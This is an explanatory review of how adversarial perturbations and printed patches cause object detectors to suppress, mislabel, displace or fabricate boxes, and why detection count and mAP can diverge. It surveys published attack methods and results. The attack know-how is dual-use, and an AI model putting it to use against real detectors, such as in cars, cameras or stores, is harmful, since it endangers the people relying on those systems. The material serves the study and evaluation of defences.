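# How adversarial attacks affect detection count versus localisation and classification accuracy in object detectors

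## How detectors produce boxes and how the boxes are scored

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, ideally one for each object in view. Each rectangle, or bounding box, has a class label ("person", "bus") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A box with its label and score is called a detection. Self-driving cars, security cameras and shelf-counting software depend on these detections.

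The tutorial *Predict on an Image*, from Ultralytics, which maintains a popular line of detectors, shows a typical output. In a street photograph, the model detects one bus with a confidence score of 0.88 and four people with scores of 0.87, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.65. The person with the lowest score is cut off by the left edge of the picture.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image that makes this list wrong. The list may get shorter, or it may stay about as long while the boxes are in the wrong places or have the wrong labels. Counting the boxes requires only the detector's output, but checking them requires ground truth (boxes and classes that human annotators have marked on the image), which isn't available for images from a camera on the road. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, argue that the main tools for monitoring and defending detectors rely on the count and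 the accuracy falling together, and that nobody had measured whether they do. The count and the accuracy come from different stages of the same process, and some of the gap between them arises there, before any attack.

### From the image to the final list

A detector first predicts far more boxes than it returns. The original YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), is a simple example. It divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes for each of the 49 cells, which gives 98 candidates whatever the image contains.

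Each candidate consists of five numbers: two for the centre, two for the width and height, and a confidence value. Training pushes the confidence towards the overlap between the box and the real object, or towards zero if the cell holds no object. Later detectors often have a similar output called objectness, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. Each YOLO cell also predicts the probability of each class, assuming an object is present. The detector multiplies this probability by the confidence, so a candidate with a confidence of 0.8 and a "dog" probability of 0.9 gets a dog score of 0.72.

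A single score therefore combines whether something is there, what it is, and how well the box fits, so an attack that lowers any of the three lowers the score. Some detectors have no separate objectness output and use class confidence instead, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. Detectors can also generate candidate boxes in other ways. Anchor-based detectors start with preset boxes of various shapes and adjust them, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then refine and classify them.

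A confidence threshold then removes every box below a fixed score. Ultralytics' *Configuration* page gives 0.25 as the default for ordinary use. Because several of the remaining boxes often cover the same object, non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes the boxes of that class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the highest-scoring box still left. Redmon and colleagues found that NMS added only 2–3% to the original YOLO's accuracy, because the model's grid already spreads the boxes out.

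The detection count is the number of boxes, correct or not, left after both filters, so it depends on the filter settings. Ultralytics sets the permitted overlap at 0.5 for prediction, whereas Kang and Baek use 0.65, which leaves more near-duplicates. NMS also usually compares boxes only within a class, so a "car" box and a "truck" box on the same vehicle both remain.

Detectors with a fixed set of queries skip most of this. They follow DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). DETR has 100 slots, called object queries, each of which outputs either a box with a class or a "no object" label. During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, and the unpaired slots learn to output "no object". The slots also exchange information inside the network, so duplicates are rare and NMS is unnecessary. When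 Carion and colleagues applied NMS to the final layer's output, accuracy dropped slightly because NMS deleted correct boxes.

The number of slots also limits the detection count. *MDETR* (2021), which builds on DETR, calls it a de facto upper bound on how many objects the model can detect at once, and Ultralytics gives a limit of 300 results for its RT-DETR models for the same reason. An attacker can suppress every detection from such a model but cannot add detections beyond this limit.

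### How much overlap is enough

To decide whether a box is right, evaluators measure how well it fits the ground-truth box. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

IoU falls faster than most people expect. Take a box of 100 by 100 pixels and slide it sideways by d pixels. The shared area is 100 × (100 − d) and the combined area is 100 × (100 + d), so

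IoU = (100 − d) / (100 + d).

If a predicted box exactly matches a true box 100 pixels square, shifting it 50 pixels sideways leaves half of it on the object but lowers the IoU to 50/150, or 1/3. The IoU stays at or above 0.5 for sideways shifts of up to about 33 pixels, and at or above 0.75 for shifts of up to about 14. Shifting the box both sideways and down lowers the IoU to 0.5 after about 18 pixels in each direction.

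These distances scale with the object. The IoU of a box 20 pixels wide falls to 0.5 after a sideways shift of less than 7 pixels, so a shift that hardly matters for a nearby bus can make a distant pedestrian count as missed. IoU also doesn't distinguish errors in position from errors in size. A box with the right centre but sides 41% too long scores about 0.5 as well.

### Precision, recall and mean average precision

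Evaluators fix an IoU threshold, usually 0.5, and go through the detections from the highest score down. A detection is a true positive if its IoU with a real object of the same class meets the threshold and no earlier detection has been matched to that object. Any other detection is a false positive, including a second box on an object that is already matched. A real object with no matching detection is a false negative, or miss.

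A well-placed box with the wrong label therefore counts as two errors, a false positive for the predicted class and a miss for the true class. A box that overlaps its object too little also counts as both a false positive and a miss.

Two ratios summarise the tally. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are right. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how far down the list the evaluator reads. Suppose that a test set contains four people and the detector returns five "person" boxes:

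| Score | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.15 | right | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that these pairs trace. At each level of recall, the usual method takes the highest precision at that level or any higher one. Here that precision is 1.00 for the first half of the recall axis and 0.80 for the second half, so AP = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the APs over all classes.

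The names of these scores vary between papers. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for an average over several IoU thresholds. The evaluation code for COCO, a set of everyday photographs that many detection papers test on, averages this way. The copy on Hugging Face defaults to ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and 101 recall levels. Attack papers generally use a single threshold of 0.5, according to Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. This version is commonly called mAP@50.

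It measures position only coarsely. For the 100-pixel object above, a box shifted by 30 pixels gets full credit, while one shifted by 36 pixels gets none.

### Two thresholds, two sets of boxes

The detection count and mAP are usually computed from different sets of detections. Kang and Baek count detections that score at least 0.25 but compute mAP@50 from all those that score at least 0.001. This is common practice, and Ultralytics uses the same defaults, 0.25 for prediction and 0.001 for validation. According to its documentation, raising the validation threshold to a value like 0.25 can lower mAP.

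In the five-box example, a threshold of 0.25 gives a count of four because the last box scores only 0.15. But that box is correct and still counts toward mAP. Deleting it lowers the AP from 0.90 to 0.69.

Real detectors also produce such boxes. When Ultralytics lowers the confidence threshold on the bus photograph from 0.25 to 0.1, the number of boxes rises from five to seven, adding another person and a stop sign. To increase DETR's AP, Carion and colleagues replace each "no object" prediction with the second-highest-scoring class and submit the box with that class's low confidence. This adds 2 points of AP compared with leaving the empty slots out, although someone counting objects would want them left out.

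A second difference matters more under attack. AP depends on the order of the scores but not on their size. Dividing all five scores in the table by three leaves only two boxes above 0.25, which halves the count. The AP is still 0.90, because the order has not changed and every box is still above 0.001. With the original scores, moving each box 40 pixels sideways off its 100-pixel-wide person leaves the count at four but reduces the AP at an IoU of 0.5 to zero.

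Both cases are artificial, and a real attack will disturb scores, positions and labels together. But they show that the detection count and the accuracy score cannot be inferred from each other. The count can fall while the ranking of boxes stays intact, or hold steady when no box is correct. A comparison between the two measures, such as the Quality Corruption Index that Kang and Baek propose, subtracts a loss on one list of boxes from a loss on another.

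### What an attacker changes

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of pixel changes, often too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a model's output wrong. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures its errors. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise that loss. A detector's loss typically has separate terms for class, position and objectness, as Winter and colleagues explain, so the attacker can choose which kind of error to cause. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

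The budget, written epsilon, limits the size of the perturbation. Under the most common rule (the ℓ∞ norm), no pixel value may change by more than epsilon, so an epsilon of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm limits the overall change instead, so a few pixels may change a lot. Attacks in two papers may differ in strength even if both report the same epsilon. Winter and colleagues found one method that treats epsilon as a limit on each step of the optimisation, and another that changed pixels by up to 7 with epsilon set to 5.

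Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes how the loss responds to every pixel, shifts each pixel in the harmful direction, and clips any total change that exceeds epsilon. Kang and Baek run ten steps of a quarter of epsilon each, with epsilon set to 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. Without clipping, ten steps could change a pixel by 2.5 times epsilon. PGD minimises their loss, which is the sum of the detection confidences over all the detector's output cells and has no term for position or class. One would expect boxes to fall below the confidence threshold and disappear.

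PGD needs the network's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the results, and a grey-box attacker knows part of the design. Attackers without access to the gradients commonly use a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a substitute model and applying it to the target. This often works badly when the two models have different designs. Winter and colleagues report that recent attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, the family that includes DETR.

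An adversarial patch changes only one region of the image, usually a rectangle. Most patches are not designed to be invisible, so their pixels can change far more than in a faint perturbation, and an attacker can print the patch and stick it on a real object. To keep the patch effective when filmed or photographed, attackers optimise it over many simulated changes of lighting and viewing angle, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as expectation over transformation.

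Papers on all of these attacks tend to report the damage as a drop in mAP. Winter and colleagues consider mAP an excellent measure of a detector's overall performance but object that it does not isolate what a particular attack did. In the five-box example, AP fell to zero when the boxes slid 40 pixels. It would also be zero if all the boxes were removed or if every "person" became a "dog". Adding ten false "person" boxes with scores above 0.95 to the original five would lower AP from 0.90 to 0.27, even though all four people would still have a correct box. A drop in mAP alone therefore does not show whether an attack removed, moved or relabelled the boxes, or added false ones.

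## Kinds of detection failure and their effect on the count

An attack can make a detector fail in several ways, and most of them do not lower the detection count. The count falls when boxes disappear, stays about the same when boxes have the wrong label or position, and rises when boxes appear on empty background. The type of failure depends largely on the quantity the attacker optimises, although attacks often cause failures their designers did not intend.

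### Telling the failures apart

In suppression, also called vanishing or hiding, detections disappear. In mislabelling, the box stays on its object but has the wrong class. In displacement, the detector still returns a box for the object, but the box no longer fits. In fabrication, boxes appear where there is no object.

Winter and colleagues classify published attacks by outcome. Their categories include mislabelling, fabrication and vanishing but not displacement, so they list ShiftAttack, which only moves the predicted boxes, under "other outputs". Their "random output" category covers attacks that aim at no particular failure. Such an attack may make some objects in an image vanish, mislabel others and add false boxes. "Mixed output" would be a clearer name, because the attack need not involve chance.

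Most failures can be classified by comparing the predicted boxes with the ground truth. If no box overlaps a real object, that object's detection is lost. A box that fits an object but has the wrong class is mislabelled, and a box that overlaps an object with an IoU below 0.5 is displaced. A box that overlaps no object is a fabrication.

Displacement is hard to identify when a box moves completely off its object. A detector's output does not record where a box came from, so this looks the same as one box vanishing and another appearing elsewhere. Evaluators have to choose a minimum overlap for calling a box displaced, and any such cut-off is a convention.

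Mislabelling can also change the count slightly. If a person and a dog stand close together and an attack changes both labels to "bus", the two boxes share a class and NMS may delete one as a duplicate.

### Six outcomes for one image

Suppose an image contains five objects of the same class, each 100 pixels square. On the clean image the detector returns five correct boxes, each with a score of 0.9. Six different attacks could have these results:

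| Case | What happens to the boxes | Detection count | Correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five vanish | 0 | 0 |
| B | All five stay in place with wrong labels | 5 | 0 |
| C | All five move until their IoU is 0.33 | 5 | 0 |
| D | All five vanish and five appear on background | 5 | 0 |
| E | Each splits into two fragments with IoU below 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| F | All five stay and 20 lower-scoring false boxes join them | 25 | 5 |

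Case C is the 50-pixel sideways shift from the earlier IoU example. In case E, a fragment that covers 40% of the object has an IoU of 0.4. The two fragments do not overlap, so NMS keeps both.

Someone who checked only the count would notice cases A, E and F but miss B, C and D. Case F is the only one in which every object still has a correct box. Average precision (AP) at an IoU of 0.5 is zero in cases A to E. It is 1.00 in case F because all 20 false boxes rank below the five correct ones. If the false boxes had scored above 0.9, the count would still be 25 but AP would be 0.20.

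AP therefore does not fall in the case with the largest change in the count, but it drops to zero in three cases where the count stays the same. These cases are simpler than real attacks, which usually have no effect on some objects and different effects on others.

### How the objective shapes the failure

An attack tends to produce the failures that most change its objective, the number that the attacker pushes up or down.

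Kang and Baek's attack lowers the sum of the detector's confidences. Suppose the five boxes above have confidences of 0.9 and five empty candidates have confidences of 0.1, for a sum of 5.0. If the five real boxes drop to 0.1, as in case A, the sum falls to 1.0. If the five empty candidates also rise to 0.9, as in case D, the sum returns to 5.0. Creating false boxes therefore doesn't help an attack that lowers confidence.

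Raising the detector's training loss works differently. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, write out the loss of YOLOv4, a later member of the YOLO family. Its objectness part penalises two opposite mistakes. With C for the predicted objectness:

- a candidate on a real object adds −ln(C), which is large when C is low;
- an empty candidate adds −ln(1 − C), which is large when C is high. A weight between 0 and 1 multiplies this part.

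Lowering the score of one real object from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the loss by about 2.2. Raising the score of one empty candidate from 0.1 to 0.9 adds the same amount before weighting. Case A therefore adds 11 to the loss, while case D adds 22 if the weight is 1. An attacker who wants a high loss would prefer D to A at any weight above zero.

There are also far more empty candidates than objects. The original YOLO has 98 candidates, so an image with five objects leaves about 93 places where a false box could raise the loss. Wrong labels and shifted boxes also raise the loss, through its class and position terms, and attackers can target either term on its own. Nothing in the objective favours an empty output, but this doesn't prove that a loss-raising attack will fabricate boxes, because some changes to the output are harder to achieve with faint pixel changes than others.

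Many attacks have a narrower objective. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes two early examples for two-stage detectors. DAG aims to make the detector mislabel objects by lowering the score of the correct class in each proposed region and raising that of a randomly chosen wrong class. RAP lowers objectness and pushes box coordinates towards large errors, so an object that keeps its box may still have a badly placed one. *NumbOD* (2024) similarly shifts and shrinks boxes while pushing objects towards the background class.

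*Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) adds a loss term for fabrication. The term applies to candidate boxes that overlap a patch placed in the background but no real object. It raises the score of each box's highest-scoring object class above the background score, so that the detector reports an object there.

### Similar losses of mAP, very different counts

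Chow and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of attack objectives on the same detectors. Their attacks, called TOG, come in vanishing, fabrication, mislabelling and untargeted versions. The vanishing and fabrication attacks both use the objectness loss the detector would have if the image contained no objects. The vanishing attack lowers this loss, which empties the output, and the fabrication attack raises it, which fills the output with boxes.

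In a mislabelling attack, the attacker keeps the boxes the detector found on the clean image, gives them new labels, and alters the image to reduce the training loss computed against these relabelled boxes. Each new label is the wrong class to which the detector gave either the highest or the lowest probability.

The team tested YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN, mostly on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. Each attack changed pixel values by at most about 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the mAP for one YOLOv3 model alongside the change in count, which the paper plots as curves and describes in words:

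| Attack | mAP | Detection count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43% | baseline |
| Vanishing | 0.32% | much lower |
| Fabrication | 0.25% | much higher |
| Mislabelling, most likely wrong class | 3.15% | almost unchanged |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 2.80% | almost unchanged |

The vanishing and fabrication attacks differ by less than a tenth of a point in mAP but have opposite effects on the count. Chow and colleagues plot the counts for three detectors over a range of confidence thresholds, and the same pattern appears throughout. So an ordinary detector's count can vary independently of its accuracy, at least when an attacker sets out to separate them.

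The fabrication result is much worse than case F, where accuracy held up. For mAP to fall to 0.25%, either the correct boxes must be missing or a very large number of false boxes must outrank them. The published figures are not enough to tell which happened.

The mislabelling result does look like case B. Chow and colleagues found that when the attacker chose the least likely class as the target, fewer than 80% of objects took that label, but close to 100% had a well-placed box with any wrong label.

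Their success rates for the other two attacks are less specific. A vanishing attack succeeds on an object if no box overlaps the original detection enough after the attack. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, case C would count as total success, although five boxes remain. A fabrication attack succeeds on an image if the count rises, so case D would fail despite its five false boxes, and case E would succeed even though its extra boxes cover parts of real objects.

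Similar variants exist for newer detectors. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called AFOG on twelve transformer-based models. The general version attacks the boxes and classes that the model found on the clean image. As it runs, it also learns a map of which pixels to change most. The vanishing version pushes the model towards an empty list of detections. The fabrication version treats every prediction the model makes as a certain object, including the unlikely ones that a threshold would normally remove.

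| Model | No attack | General | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

These are mAP scores in per cent on COCO photographs. The vanishing version of the attack lowered mAP more than the general version on eleven of the twelve models. Yahn and colleagues report no detection counts, so we do not know how much the number of detections differs between the two versions. On AlignDETR, the two versions reduce mAP to 1.6% and 1.4%, and a reader could not identify the attack from the score alone.

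### Attacks that flood the output

Some attackers raise the count on purpose by exploiting NMS, which keeps boxes that do not overlap. Winter and colleagues describe how Daedalus shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so the detector returns an extremely dense set of false positives. The result resembles an extreme version of case E, with many small boxes replacing a few large ones.

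Phantom Sponges also targets speed. It uses the same perturbation on every image to add so many non-existent objects that comparing their boxes in NMS slows the detector down. The attack is also designed to preserve the detections of real objects. If it does, the result is close to case F, with a very high count and a correct box on every real object, so checking for a fall in accuracy would be a poor way to notice the attack.

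Winter and colleagues give no counts for either method. Detectors such as DETR should be less vulnerable because they have no NMS step to overload, although an attacker could still fill all their prediction slots.

Kang and Baek point out that Daedalus output looks nothing like normal output. A monitor that checks for unusually high counts as well as low ones could catch it. Cases B, C and D are harder to catch because the number of boxes stays plausible.

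### When an attack causes a different failure

The detector's response may differ from the attacker's objective, as tests with printed patches show. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, built a shelf like those in shops without staff, where a camera and a detector identify the products. They trained a hiding patch for suppression, a creating patch for fabrication and an altering patch for mislabelling. They placed printed patches in view of a YOLOv5 detector for 150 consecutive frames at a time.

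| Patch | Success, snacks | Success, fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Creating | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Altering | 10.1% | 10.2% |

Covering the product does not fully explain the hiding rates. When the team put a patch of random noise on one snack and one fruit, the detector still classified them correctly in all but four frames for the snack and two for the fruit. The three rates measure different events, so they are only a rough guide to relative difficulty. They are also averages over classes that vary widely. Some creating patches never worked, while others worked on most of the products tested.

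Altering an object's class was the hardest attack because the original class's score has to fall while the target class's score, which starts near zero, has to rise. YOLOv5 multiplies objectness by class confidence, so a partial change can remove the box. Suppose objectness stays at 0.9 while confidence in the original class falls from 0.95 to 0.2 and confidence in the target class rises from 0.01 to 0.2. Both products are then 0.18, which is below a threshold of 0.25, so the detector drops the box.

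This fits the shelf results, where the number of frames with any detection usually fell sharply when altering failed, so the patch had partly hidden the product. A digital test on Faster R-CNN with fruit images was more extreme. One altering patch achieved the intended relabelling only 2.1% of the time, slightly less often than random noise, yet it reduced mAP from 0.994 to 0.105, compared with 0.267 for the noise. Na and colleagues explain that the patch caused missed detections but could not raise the target class enough. An attacker who wants case B may therefore get case A, and the count drops even though lowering it was not part of the attack's objective.

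Conversely, an attack meant to remove all detections can leave almost all of them in place. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, added the same perturbation to every frame of a video to remove the boxes predicted by Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object. Their loss function targets the object outlines and the confidence of detections above a threshold.

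They measured the box ratio, the number of boxes in the attacked video divided by the number in the clean one. A ratio of 0 means that every box has gone, and a ratio above 1 means that the attack has added boxes. All the methods they compared used the same loss but differed in how they searched for a perturbation and how they limited it:

| Method | PETS2009 (people outdoors) | CW4C (a street junction) |
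|---|---|---|
| AO-Exp, their own method | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| LoRa-PGD, full rank | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| LoRa-PGD, 10% rank | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| FW-Nucl | 1.04 | 0.82 |

On PETS2009, AO-Exp removed 94% of the boxes, while FW-Nucl slightly increased their number. The loss function cannot explain this difference, but the number of iterations may explain part of it, since AO-Exp ran for 100 and FW-Nucl for 30. Results also vary a lot between scenes. For the 10% version of LoRa-PGD, the ratio of boxes after the attack to boxes before it averages 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some scenes may have lost most of their boxes while others gained some.

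A ratio of 1.04 could mean that the attack failed and left the original boxes in place, or that it produced something like B, C or D. An average near 1 can also result from suppression in some scenes and fabrication in others. The box ratio that Jacob and colleagues use is a good measure of suppression when it is close to zero, but it is much less informative when it is close to one.

The kind of failure can also change when an attack transfers to another model. Chow and colleagues show an image of a person and a bicycle that they altered to fool SSD300. Their vanishing attack also removed all detections from SSD512, a closely related model. The attack that made SSD300 label both objects as buses produced false boxes on SSD512. This is only one image, but an attacker who relies on transfer may have less control over the number of detections than over whether the detector makes an error.

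### Do untargeted attacks always suppress?

Kang and Baek say that untargeted attacks on ordinary detectors mainly suppress detections, and that this has held for every architecture evaluated so far. They say less visible failures have always required a more complex, targeted attack. If they are right, a fall in the count looks like a dependable warning sign.

Part of the problem is that the word "untargeted" covers attacks with different effects. Chow and colleagues use it for attacks in which any wrong output counts as success, and Winter and colleagues place all their random-output attacks in the same group. Kang and Baek's attack is untargeted because it is not aimed at a particular class or object, but it minimises confidence, so it is in effect a vanishing attack.

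An attack that lowers confidence removed 99.6% of the detections and 95.9% of the mAP on YOLOv3-tiny, an ordinary detector, at a budget of 8/255. It also suppressed detections on two other ordinary detectors. These results confirm that lowering confidence usually removes boxes, although one spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, was an exception. They do not cover attacks that raise the whole training loss.

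The available examples suggest that the outcome is mixed, even for the same attack on the same detector. Chow and colleagues ran their untargeted attack, which raises all three parts of the loss, on four sample images with Faster R-CNN. In three of them, the detector returned only false objects. In the fourth, a picture of two cats, it returned nothing.

Choi and Tian also describe many false positives when they maximise YOLOv4's objectness loss, as one would expect from the two-part formula. General AFOG is not designed to create new boxes, but Yahn and colleagues show an image in which it fabricated many around a distant person while failing to disrupt the main subject.

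These examples show that suppression doesn't always happen. They don't show how often it happens, because there are far too few of them and papers choose sample images to illustrate a point. The mAP over the full test set doesn't show how often it happens either. Untargeted TOG lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 2.64%, but any mixture of cases A to E could produce such a fall.

It is still an open question whether detection count and accuracy fall together when an attacker simply maximises the training loss, because none of these papers reports a detection count under such an attack. Chow and colleagues came closest in 2020, when they published both mAP and detection counts for their vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks but left the untargeted attack out of the count curves. Kang and Baek believe that their YOLOv3-tiny result is the first explicit measurement of whether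 count and accuracy fall together on an ordinary detector. The TOG results had already shown that the two need not fall together when an attacker chooses the kind of failure.

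## Attacks on class labels and attacks on box positions

An attack on a detector's whole training loss can cause several kinds of failure at once, so researchers have tried to separate them by attacking one part of the loss at a time. Attacks on the class part and attacks on the position part each damage both labels and positions, and position is harder to damage alone. If each attack affected only the labels or box positions it targeted, the detection count would stay the same.

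### Splitting the loss

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, write the training loss of a detector as a sum of two terms:

loss = classification loss + localisation loss.

They work mainly with SSD, a 2016 detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass. SSD has no objectness output. It treats "background" as one more class, so its classification loss covers both whether an object is there and what it is. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, spell out the two terms:

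- The classification loss adds −ln(p) for each candidate box, where p is the probability of the right answer. For a candidate on an object the right answer is the object's class, and for any other candidate it is "background".
- The localisation loss adds up the errors in each box's coordinates, width and height. It includes only candidates on real objects.

An attack that raises the classification loss can lower the detection count, raise it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the detector gives a candidate on a person a probability of 0.9 for "person", and the attack lowers this to 0.05. The candidate's loss rises from 0.1 to 3.0, wherever the lost probability goes. If most of it goes to "dog", the box stays but has the wrong label. If most of it goes to "background", the box vanishes. The loss also rises when a background candidate gains a high probability for some object, which adds a false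 box. In Zhang and Wang's sample detections under a class-only attack, even with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, one box has the wrong label, a horse and a person have vanished, and a chair is detected where there is none.

The localisation loss contains no class scores. An attack that affected only this loss would move each box off its object without changing its label or confidence. Each object usually has several candidate boxes, and the detection count would stay the same unless the attack moved them in different directions. NMS would then no longer treat them as duplicates, and the count would rise.

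### What each attack does to accuracy

Zhang and Wang ran PGD on each term separately, with a budget of 8, on the PASCAL VOC test images. Dong and colleagues later ran the same two attacks on their own version of SSD. The scores are mAP@50 in per cent:

| Model and dataset | No attack | Class attack | Position attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD on VOC (Zhang and Wang) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| SSD on VOC (Dong and colleagues) | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
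| SSD on COCO (Dong and colleagues) | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Either attack alone is enough to bring the detector's scores close to zero. The position attack does more damage in Zhang and Wang's test and less in both of Dong and colleagues' tests, but the scores are too close to zero for the order to mean much.

The two models also differ. Zhang and Wang trained theirs from scratch and kept its batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. Dong and colleagues removed those layers and started from a model already trained on clean images.

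Zhang and Wang also examined the candidates before NMS, since an mAP of zero does not by itself show that the position attack moved the boxes. For candidates whose starting boxes overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.5, they measured the class accuracy and the average IoU of the predicted boxes. With a single PGD step this time, the class attack and the position attack each lowered both measures.

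They offer two explanations. The first is that both tasks use the same base network, which turns the image into features before separate branches predict classes and boxes, so a change that corrupts the features harms both tasks. The second is that NMS links the tasks by using class scores to choose between boxes. The shared features explain this result better, because the damage was already present before NMS ran.

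### Where the two attacks conflict

Zhang and Wang argue that attacking the classification and localisation terms of the loss together does not necessarily do the most damage, because a pixel change that raises one term often lowers the other. They computed the gradient of each term with respect to every pixel and plotted one set of gradients against the other. The points did not fall along a diagonal, as they would have if the gradients had agreed, and the gradients also differed in size.

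Their version of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the classification loss by 3 units and lowers the localisation loss by 2. An attack on the sum of the two losses brightens the pixel, which makes the box fit slightly better, whereas an attack on the localisation loss alone would darken it.

Zhang and Wang also attacked one image from many random starting points, using one term or the other, and mapped the results with t-SNE, a method that plots similar items close together in two dimensions. The two groups overlapped only partly. This is visual evidence from one image, and distances on a t-SNE map can be misleading. Measuring how often the gradients disagree would have been more convincing.

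Their training experiments provide firmer evidence. In adversarial training, a detector learns from attacked images so that it withstands attacks better. Zhang and Wang trained SSD on different kinds of attack and tested every version against both (mAP@50, VOC, budget 8):

| Attacks used in training | No attack | Class attack | Position attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Class only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
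| Position only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Whole loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Stronger of class and position | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Oddly, training on position attacks protects against class attacks slightly better than training on class attacks does, and the reverse is also true. This suggests that the two attacks exploit overlapping weaknesses. Training on the whole loss gives the lowest scores on clean images and under class attacks. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the conflict between gradients. In the last version, they compute a class attack and a position attack for each image and keep whichever raises the total loss more, so the two never cancel out.

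*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) adopted this rule for a different purpose, to improve detectors on ordinary and naturally degraded photographs. Its method, Det-AdvProp, uses attacked images as extra training data. It computes each attack in a single step, usually with a budget of 1 rather than 8, and passes the attacked images through their own batch normalisation layers. It discards those layers after training, so the finished detector is no larger or slower.

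They trained EfficientDet, a family of detectors from 2020, and tested it on COCO and on COCO-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, snow and JPEG compression. Det-AdvProp raised the mAP of the D3 model from 46.8% to 47.6% on COCO. The gains on COCO-C were larger, and the team compared several choices of attack there:

| Attack used in training | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 30.1 | 31.4 |
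| Position only | 30.0 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Class only | 30.5 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Whole loss | 30.4 | 32.7 | 33.4 |
| Stronger of the two (Det-AdvProp) | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.7 |

Class attacks help more than position attacks on all three models, and Chen and colleagues infer that natural corruption may mainly harm classification. They also say that attacking the whole loss gives scores between the other two, and they take this as confirmation that the gradients conflict. The support is weak because the whole-loss version beats both single attacks on D4, the gaps are a few tenths of a point, and a blend of two attacks could score in between without any conflict. These scores also come from corrupted photographs, not attacked ones.

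Dong and colleagues found another conflict, between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. Their detector, RobustDet, uses a small network to estimate whether an image looks attacked and mixes several sets of filters accordingly, so it processes clean and attacked images differently. On VOC it scores 75.4% without an attack, 41.5% under the class attack and 45.2% under the position attack. A version also trained to reconstruct the clean image scores 74.8%, 45.9% and 49.1%, respectively.

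Because these models still work under attack, the gap between the two columns is more informative than it was for ordinary SSD. It suggests that classes are somewhat easier to damage than positions. In Dong and colleagues' sample images, the robust models' boxes also change less than their labels do. However, the order reverses on COCO, where RobustDet scores 20.6% under the class attack and 19.4% under the position attack. Dong and colleagues also point out that the classification loss rises much more under the class attack than the localisation loss does under the position attack, but this is weak evidence because the two losses measure different things.

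### Why boxes are hard to move

Position attacks look much weaker in a more recent test. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, design patches that hide pedestrians from the detectors in self-driving cars. In a pilot experiment, the attack's only objective was to reduce the IoU between the predicted box and the person. The IoU fell to about 0.6, but the detector still found the person.

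Shifting a 100-pixel-wide box sideways by 25 pixels gives an IoU of 0.6, which still counts as correct under mAP@50. Cao and colleagues explain that a detection depends on both position and confidence, and that an objective based only on IoU does not lower the confidence enough. This explains why the person stayed in the output, but not why the IoU stopped falling at 0.6.

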